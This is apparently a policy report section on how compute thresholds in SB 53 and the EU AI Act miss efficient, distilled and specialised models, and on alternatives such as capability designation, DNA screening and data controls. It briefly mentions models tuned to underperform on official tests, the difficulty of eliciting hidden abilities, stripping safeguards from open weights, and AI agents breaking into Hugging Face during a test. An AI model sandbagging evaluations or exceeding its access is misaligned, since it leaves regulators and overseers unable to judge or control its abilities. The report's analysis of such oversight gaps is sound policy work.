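Developers keep improving the design and training data of their models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which is about five years older. Both used the same amount of training compute, but the newer model scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Much of the recent improvement probably comes from data. Developers filter out poor text and add artificial examples that resemble the tasks they want a model to do well.

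Distillation can reduce training compute even further. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% as much compute to train. At that ratio, a student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the American and the European threshold. Both models were tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for current models. Somebody also still has to train the teacher.

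A developer can also start from an existing model. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model, V3, further, without a second pre-training run. If the starting model has open weights, another company can do the same, apparently without becoming a frontier developer under SB 53.

Compression reduces the hardware needed to run a model but doesn't change the compute used to train it, so compression alone doesn't bring a model under the threshold. Quantisation, a common method, stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good laptop. Many more people can then run the model on their own machines, where its developer cannot watch for misuse.

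More computation at the time of use can replace some training. A model can reason through a problem in more steps, or try several answers and keep the best. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. But it wrote out much longer reasoning before each answer, so it cost users more to run, which offset part of the saving in training.

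Compute thresholds don't count the computation used to run a model after training, which is getting cheaper. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about five- to tenfold a year because of competition, better chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the raw computing power of AI chips grew 2.6-fold. However, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper about whether governments could still restrain AI development, notes that if a dangerous task takes an enormous amount of computation at the time of use, only people with access to large clusters can carry it out.

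### How long the fall takes

Suppose an ability needs 10^26 FLOP today and efficiency improves by the same factor, g, every year. After t years the ability needs:

10^26 ÷ g^t FLOP

If an ability takes exactly 10^26 operations to train at first, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed to reproduce it falls to 10^25 after t years, where t = log 10 ÷ log g. That takes 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, 1.3 years at a sixfold gain and 0.8 years at a sixteenfold gain. The EU's lower threshold would still catch the ability during that time. But because the ability starts at the American threshold, after any improvement a developer can reproduce it without becoming a frontier developer under state law.

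The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. It measured only pre-training, so it missed most of what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have since added. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers that Google DeepMind funded. They put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using results from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that:

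ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. The researchers estimated an average k of 0.168 from families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained at several sizes with one recipe. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a gain of about sixfold a year.

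The weak point is k, the yearly gain, which Ho and colleagues estimated from 12 models in three families. Depending on the family, it ranges from a factor of 1 (no gain) to a factor of 50. At 1, the ability would never fall below the threshold, and at 50 it would do so in seven months. Their main estimate also leaves out distilled models, although distillation is one way an ability spreads.

MIRI's analysis includes distilled models and takes a simpler approach. For each level of ability, it finds the least training compute any model had used to reach that level, then measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is a sixteenfold fall per year, and a weighted average gives about sixtyfold. Results for single levels range from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, so neither summary figure is very firm. The method overstates progress if the first model to reach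 a level wasted compute, and the compute figures mostly leave out post-training. After weighing other evidence, the analyst estimates a fall of about twentyfold per year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

Anson Ho, the lead author of the sixfold estimate, has since raised it to about tenfold in the Epoch AI article, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. He says his answer might change from day to day.

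| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2024 study, pre-training only | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 year | 10^24 FLOP |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

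The threefold and sixfold rates describe how much methods have improved in general. MIRI's higher rates are closer to what a regulator needs to know because they measure "catch-up", or how soon somebody else can reach an ability with less compute once one developer has reached it. Catching up is easier because the follower knows the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's outputs.

Smaller developers may gain less than these averages. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress depends on the scale of training. One of its experiments compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. For the same performance, the transformer needed about a sixth of the compute at 10^15 FLOP and about a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements behave this way, a developer training at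 10^23 FLOP benefits less from them than one training at 10^25. The paper also attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two one-time changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. But its experiments were at least 100,000 times smaller than the training runs it applies the result to.

None of these rates measures a dangerous ability directly. The threefold rate comes from how well models predict text, and most of the others come from benchmarks of skills such as reasoning, mathematics and programming. The compute needed for a model that can help with weapons could fall faster or more slowly than the average, particularly if that ability depends on rare data. Between seven months and two years from now, a developer could probably reproduce the abilities of today's 10^26 FLOP models with a tenth of the compute, but the evidence doesn't support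 a more exact figure.

### What small models can already do

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), RAND researcher Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Puri averaged each model's results on six tests and looked at how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%.

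Size here means the number of parameters, not training compute, and a smaller model trained on more data can use as many training FLOP as a larger one. So the result shows that people can run a model with a given ability on cheaper machines, but only suggests that such a model takes less compute to train. Puri also warns that developers may tune models to do well on such tests without making them more useful. The data appear to end in spring 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

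Puri then estimated how much computation a criminal would need for several kinds of attack, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The attacks imitate real cases:

- In 2015, fraudsters posing as employees of the network company Ubiquiti took more than $46 million. The simulated version has a model write thousands of emails to about 1,000 employees.
- Around the Brexit referendum, about 13,000 automated accounts posted some 65,000 tweets in two weeks. The simulated version produces 50,000 to 100,000 posts.
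- Other simulations cover fraud with cloned voices and the mass production of fake nude images for blackmail.

Nearly all of these campaigns would run on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017, would provide more computing power than even the highest estimates call for, and Puri found that a buyer could get them second-hand for a few thousand dollars. The campaigns need far less computation than a training run. Writing 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each with a 30-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. An A100 could do that in about half an hour at its peak speed, though generating text usually runs below peak speed.

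The simulations measure how much computation the campaigns use, not whether they succeed. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns, but there is some evidence that they can do parts of the work. In one study he cites, models with as few as seven billion parameters wrote political messages that were as persuasive as those of many larger models, so an attacker would gain little from using a frontier model for that task.

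Most of these harms are well below the level of critical harm. The loss at Ubiquiti was less than 5% of SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold. American businesses lost $2.9 billion to this type of email fraud in 2023, but in many separate incidents, which the law doesn't add together. A disinformation campaign doesn't ordinarily kill people or destroy property. The EU's Code of Practice includes harmful manipulation, but its signatories assess that risk only for models with systemic risk, and models with fewer than 30 billion parameters will mostly be below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Puri's results are therefore good evidence that thresholds miss common crimes, but only weak evidence that the ability to cause a catastrophe has moved to small models. The cyber tests are more worrying, because DeepSeek V4-Pro, trained with roughly a tenth of the compute in the American threshold, matched recent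 leading models on narrow tasks.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem of common crimes. Puri found that ordinary tasks, such as predicting protein structures or training a product recommendation system, take more computation than the simulated attacks. A threshold low enough to stop the attacks would affect these tasks too.

### Ordinary models above the threshold

A fixed threshold also catches too many models as training runs grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that growth at about fivefold a year for the largest runs. To keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability, a threshold would have to fall each year, perhaps by a factor of six. To keep covering the same number of leading models, it would have to rise about as fast as the largest runs grow. A fixed figure in law does neither, so over time it misses more models that have the ability and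 catches more that are unremarkable.

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 published models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that might have. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the Claude Opus 4 figure is speculative. The list runs to mid-2025. Epoch AI's summary of its findings names Grok 4, which is not on the list, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Many of these numbers are rough because companies often don't publish the details, and in those cases Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

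The number of models above compute thresholds will probably grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 if AI investment grew much more slowly or much faster than expected. It projected more than 200 by 2030. These projections count each large training run once, so a regulator that treated every modified version as a new model would have more models to oversee. For the EU's threshold, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

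Some models above the threshold are already less capable than models below it. GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twice the European threshold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* gives it a score of 21.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025 with only 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU presumes systemic risk for a model with GPT-4's training compute but not for the far more capable DeepSeek model, which would be covered only if the Commission designated it separately.

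The AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. As of December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25.

Epoch AI concludes from its projection that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would match the American laws and exclude 23 of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Regulators would then not have to examine models that newer ones have long overtaken. But efficiency gains are a reason to leave the threshold alone or even lower it, because next year's model at 3 × 10^25 may do what this year's does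 at 10^26 or more. If the threshold were raised, the Commission would have to find such models itself and designate them one at a time. *Beyond Training* describes a proposal by Erben and colleagues for a procedure to measure and update the EU threshold, though the proposal covers only training.

Developers can already ask the Commission to lift the extra duties from a model that is no longer among the most capable. Covering too many models is therefore easier to correct than missing one, which is a reason to raise the threshold cautiously.

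### How much warning the largest models give

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this, because they think the threshold only has to catch an ability when it first appears. Governments and defenders would then learn from tests on the largest models what smaller and open models will soon be able to do.

The value of this warning depends on how long it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models in general ability in 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber ability. Once open models catch up, anyone can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, so no government could expect to recover every copy.

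Open models usually catch up before the same ability can be trained below the threshold. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, four months of progress reduces the necessary compute by a factor of only 1.8. An open-weight developer that follows a 10^27 FLOP model after four months may still need well over 10^26 FLOP, unless it distils the leader's outputs or has unusually efficient methods. A developer that trains above 10^26 FLOP has duties under the American laws, but the people who download its model do not. For public safety, the release of an open model is the more urgent deadline, and it can come a year or more before a developer can train the same ability below the threshold.

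Four months is also short compared with the schedules in these laws. If a large developer discovers a dangerous ability just after sending California a quarterly risk summary, most of the warning period could pass before the next one is due. The law's recommendations on who should be covered come only once a year. The warning starts earlier if a company tests a model and uses it internally for months before release, because open developers are usually compared with what is already on the market. But officials learn about the ability during those months only if the company finds it and reports it promptly.

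The largest model doesn't always reach a given capability well before smaller ones, either. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later. Both reached the same band on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3 and 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude, less than a tenth as much. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered only Grok-3, and testing it would have given about a week's notice of a model with similar general ability below the threshold. The EU's lower threshold would have covered both.

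The leading companies are close together too. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the best score was rising by 0.55 units a year. The tenth model was therefore roughly four months behind the first. A regulator that persuades one company to hold back a dangerous model has little time before it must persuade several others.

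A few months may be enough for defenders to fix software, but getting every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders takes much longer than four months. For such dangers, defenders would have to start work before any model has the dangerous capability, using forecasts and the results of earlier models.

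## What would cover smaller systems, and at what cost?

Lawmakers can address smaller models by changing which models or companies a frontier law covers, or by regulating something other than the model, such as the data it learns from or the materials an attacker needs. Measures of the second kind, such as getting DNA suppliers to screen their orders, often work whatever the model's size, but most deal with only one type of danger.

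### Lower compute thresholds

The simplest change is to lower the compute threshold. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American one, would cover Evo 2 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash. The developers bearing the cost would then include far more universities and small companies, because smaller training runs are proportionally cheaper. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million at 10^25 FLOP implies about $700,000 at 10^24 and $70,000 at 10^23. Most biological AI models would still fall below the 10^24 threshold. So would the drone targeting program in the earlier example, which took 3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, or about $2 of computing at the same price. A threshold low enough to cover that program would also cover students' coursework.

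Puri found a similar problem when he compared his simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns with ordinary uses of AI in business and science. He concluded that every ordinary use took more computation than any of the campaigns. If so, a government that gradually lowered a limit on computation would restrict the ordinary work first. The table gives his estimates for the ordinary uses. The botnet figure comes from his inputs (models of 2 to 30 billion parameters and posts of 50 to 100 tokens), assuming two operations per parameter per token.

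| Task | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training a recommendation system once | 10^18 to 10^19 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Simulated botnet writing 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for four hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Screening a day's email for phishing at a firm of 1,000 people | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |

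Based on these figures, Puri's conclusion is too broad, because the email filter and the call centre use less computation than the botnet. But a limit strict enough to stop the smallest botnet would also stop the protein research and the recommendation system.

All the figures except the recommendation system's measure the compute used to run a model, which a training threshold doesn't count, however low it is set. Puri's comparison therefore applies most directly to limits on who can buy or rent chips. It is also relevant to training thresholds, because the recommendation system takes about as much training as the drone's targeting program.

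A threshold for one field avoids much of this, because it doesn't cover unrelated systems such as a shop's recommendation system. Executive Order 14110 set one for biology at 10^23 FLOP, which applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Bringing it back would require Evo 2's developer and a few others to file reports, at modest cost to each. Critics can fairly object that compute is a poor guide to danger in biology. A developer could also avoid the rule by training on slightly more text than DNA.

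Legislators could prevent that by counting only the compute spent on biological data. Compute would still be a rough measure of danger, so this kind of threshold suits a light duty such as registration better than an expensive one.

### Capability thresholds and designation

Under a capability threshold, a developer's duties depend on how its model performs in tests, so a small model with a dangerous ability is covered just as a large one would be. The EU has a partial version of this, since Article 51 and Annex XIII of the AI Act let the Commission designate general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk.

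This power works well for an efficient or distilled model that matches the leading models, but less well once the leading models improve. An open-weight model released in 2027 might match the abilities that led companies to add biological safeguards in 2025. It could help an attacker as much as the 2025 models could, even though it may be far behind the best models of 2027. A fixed capability threshold would still cover it. The Commission also can't use this power on a protein-design model that it doesn't consider general-purpose, however dangerous the model's designs are.

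Much of the cost moves to the regulator, which has to find worrying models and test them or check the developers' own tests. Puri warns that this requires a technically skilled body with enough money to keep its tests up to date. He adds that a dishonest developer could tune a model to do badly on the official tests while keeping its harmful abilities.

Testing every model thoroughly would be far too expensive, but a regulator can first narrow the list, as the Global Risk Index did with biological tools. Models that deliberately underperform on tests are a harder problem. Testers can train a model further to bring out hidden abilities, but they need access to its weights and can't be sure they have found them all.

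### Rules for the developer

Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale University have argued for regulating the developer instead of the model. The law would select companies using a measure such as total spending on AI research, then set duties for how each company manages risk across all its work.

The state laws are only partly based on the company. SB 53 has a revenue test, but it matters only for companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. A rule based on the company alone would cover a laboratory that state law now leaves out because its best model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, even though it earns billions of dollars. It would also cover the smaller models that the leading companies release alongside their largest ones.

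*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a practical case for examining the whole company. Its many co-authors include Ball and Ramakrishnan, and not all of them endorse every claim. The paper argues that risk comes from how software, hardware and management interact, so an auditor who tests one model in isolation can miss it. A company can also cause harm with a system it never releases. Six months after the paper, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which fits this argument well.

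The companies would pay for the audits, which gives auditors a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues want to explore other ways of paying, and say the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a loss of quality. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

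A threshold based on company size would not cover small developers, such as a university, a startup that distils a leading model, or an anonymous group that fine-tunes one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against such thresholds partly for this reason.

Brundage and colleagues avoid some of the problem by defining frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best system, whoever made them. Leading open-weight models would count, since they are usually only months behind. But someone has to test a model to know how far behind it is, so a law using this definition would also need a capability threshold.

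### Controls on the most dangerous biological data

Restricting the riskiest data could limit what even a very small biological AI model learns, because these models depend heavily on data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels by how much they could help a model predict or design dangerous viruses. The vast majority of biological data falls into Level 0, which has no restrictions, while Level 4 contains measurements of what makes viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous.

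Access rules become stricter at each level. At level 1 the owner would log who uses the data, at level 2 users would have to prove their identity, and at level 3 they would need approval for a particular use. Level 4 adds screening in advance.

At the top two levels, researchers would run their programs on the data inside a secure computing system instead of downloading the data, and could take out only results that had passed a check. OpenSAFELY already handles English health records this way, but such systems have not yet been proven for large AI training runs.

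Early evidence suggests that excluding data from training limits a model's abilities. The protein model ESM3 did worse on virus-related tests when its developers excluded viral proteins, and Evo 2 did poorly on some tasks involving human viruses after a similar exclusion. But when some of Bloomfield's co-authors fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data that had been left out, its predictions improved. Excluding data therefore achieves little if anyone can download the same data and fine-tune the model on it.

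The proposed rules would cover only new data, from private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write them. Much of the burden would fall on scientists, who would face paperwork and delays. At the US National Institutes of Health, committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide on a request, so the proposal includes guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. Congress would pay to build the secure computing system, and user fees would support its operation. The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

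The scheme's main weakness is that existing data would stay public, and some models already predict how well a virus will spread or survive from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from such plentiful data, restricting rare measurements will achieve little. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise the scheme. For now, they argue that data is a comparatively good place to intervene because producing biological data takes money and expertise, while computing power and programming help are widely available. Other countries with large biological laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, since data published in one country is available in all of them.

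### Managed access to specialised tools

The developer of a specialised tool can keep it on its own servers, check who the users are, record what they do and refuse some requests. OpenAI already limits GPT-Rosalind to approved users. A law could require these controls for the riskiest biological tools, such as those the Global Risk Index rates "Red", even those that no practical compute threshold would cover.

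Universities make the great majority of biological AI models, so they would bear much of the burden. A research group that can now publish its model as a file would instead have to run a secure service for years and vet prospective users. Other scientists, who commonly adapt these tools, would lose some freedom to do so.

Managed access also comes too late for tools people have already downloaded, including most of the Red ones. It could still limit access to future tools, which may be much better at design. To keep the burden small, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a secure data system could withhold the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Developers who used only ordinary data could publish as they do now.

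### Screening DNA orders

When a DNA supplier's screening software matches an order to a known danger, the supplier investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The process is the same whether the design came from a frontier model, a university's protein model or a textbook.

Many suppliers already screen voluntarily. Gammack, who has worked at one, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A supplier that doesn't screen may win the order instead. He wants one national rule because a dishonest buyer could easily get around separate state laws, such as California's proposed AB 1864.

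The White House issued a national DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, but it covers only people and organisations that receive federal money for the life sciences. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these recipients may buy DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check their customers, report suspicious orders, and screen sequences with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. It takes full effect in October 2027. Violators can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. A future administration could revise the policy.

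A bill in Congress would cover privately funded buyers too. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, comes from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It gives the Department of Commerce a year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA, or equipment for making it, to people in the United States. The bill's main provisions are:

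- Suppliers must screen both orders and customers, and share some information so that they can detect a dangerous order divided among several companies.
- Auditors must test suppliers at random intervals, including by trying to get dangerous orders past them.
- Violations cost up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company.
- Universities and other institutions with a good record can get faster review, and clearly harmless products can be exempt from customer checks.

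S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 January 2026. On 12 November, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, urged Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce S. 3741 if it doesn't pass by early January 2027.

Mandatory DNA synthesis screening has wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out, so it is easy for the AI companies to support screening. The manufacturers' support carries more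 weight because they would pay for it, though a common rule would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them.

An attacker could try to order DNA from abroad. About 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. S. 3741 would cover a Chinese supplier's sales to American customers but not its sales to anyone else. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market. That is plausible for large exporters but less so for small companies that sell only in their own country.

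Screening also has to keep up with technology. Wittmann and colleagues found that even updated software missed a small fraction of redesigned proteins. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) concede that current screening is no longer enough by itself, because of new laboratory methods and more capable AI agents. This carries some weight because they work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has long promoted screening. They remain optimistic about better screening software, and want to add checks at other physical steps, such as contract laboratories.

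Much remains to be done. By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry reached both goals, some suppliers would let a dangerous order through. Screening can make a biological attack harder, but it does nothing about cyberattacks, armed drones or most chemical weapons.

### Liability and criminal law

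Criminal law already applies to someone who builds a biological weapon, breaks into a computer network or commits fraud, whatever model they used. It needs no compute threshold and adds no cost for honest developers. But prosecution normally comes after the harm, and the threat of it may not deter someone who expects to die in the attack or works for a foreign government. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but Russia does not extradite its citizens.

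Civil liability could give even the developer of a small model a reason to take precautions such as testing, if courts could make it pay for harm that its carelessness helped cause. But the damage threshold for critical harm is $1 billion, and a company worth $5 million can lose only what it has. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore gives it little more reason to prevent a $1 billion disaster than a $5 million one. If the attacker used an open-weight model on a private machine, the victims may also be unable to prove which model it was.

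Compulsory insurance could help with the first problem, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has good reason to inspect the developer's precautions. Developers would bear the cost through their premiums. But insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. If insurers won't cover a small developer, compulsory insurance would effectively ban its model.

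### Oversight of large-scale use

A regulator could also watch how people run models. *Beyond Training* describes a hypothetical model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses more computation when it runs to do what would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. Its developer would have no duties under the training thresholds, but a cloud company might notice the heavy use.

Cloud companies could verify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, keep records and cut off those who break the rules. The paper assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and finds that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. The technology may still not be ready for regulators. The assessment assumes a cooperative cloud company and a user with low or moderate abilities, and none of the 20 methods is adequate against a capable state running its own models.

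This approach would reach distilled and open-weight models when people run them on rented computers. It is most useful where more computation would do more harm, which Puri accepts is the case for mass surveillance and drone swarms. Cloud companies would pay for the checks, and their customers would lose some privacy. The checks would have to deal with a huge number of small everyday requests, many of them private, whereas a large training run is one long job for a known customer.

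People who run models on their own machines would escape this oversight. The fraud campaigns Puri describes need only second-hand chips, and he notes that designing a deadly pathogen might take very little computation. Supporters can reply that the strongest open models are too large for ordinary computers, so many criminals would have to rent more powerful ones. But they might not rent enough to attract attention, since DeepSeek V4-Pro's attempts at AISI's cyber range cost so little.

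### The options applied to four systems

The first system in the table is a frontier model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and the second is a distilled open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The third is a university's protein model with one billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens with 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The fourth is the drone's targeting program, at 3 × 10^18 FLOP. Rules on autonomous weapons matter more for the drone than anything in the table.

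| Option | Frontier model | Distilled open-weight model | University protein model | Military vision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General threshold of 10^24 FLOP | Already covered | Yes | No | No |
| Biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP | No | No | No, at 6% of the threshold | No |
| Designation by capability, as in the EU | Already covered | Yes, if it matches the most advanced models | No, because it is not general-purpose | No, because the Act excludes military systems |
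| Rules for large developers | Yes | Only if a large developer made it | No | Only if a large AI developer made it and the law has no military exemption |
| Biological data controls | Only if it uses restricted data | Only if it uses restricted data | Only if it uses restricted data | No |
| Managed access | Yes; developers already do this for some abilities | No, once the weights are public | Yes, if nobody has published it yet | No |
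| DNA screening | Yes, when an attacker orders DNA | Yes, when an attacker orders DNA | Yes, when an attacker orders DNA | No |
| Liability and criminal law | Yes, mostly after harm | Yes, but the model may be hard to identify | Yes, but the university may be unable to pay | Criminal law for private attackers; the law of war for armies |
| Oversight of large-scale use | Yes | Only on rented computers | Rarely, because it needs little computation | No, because it runs on the drone |
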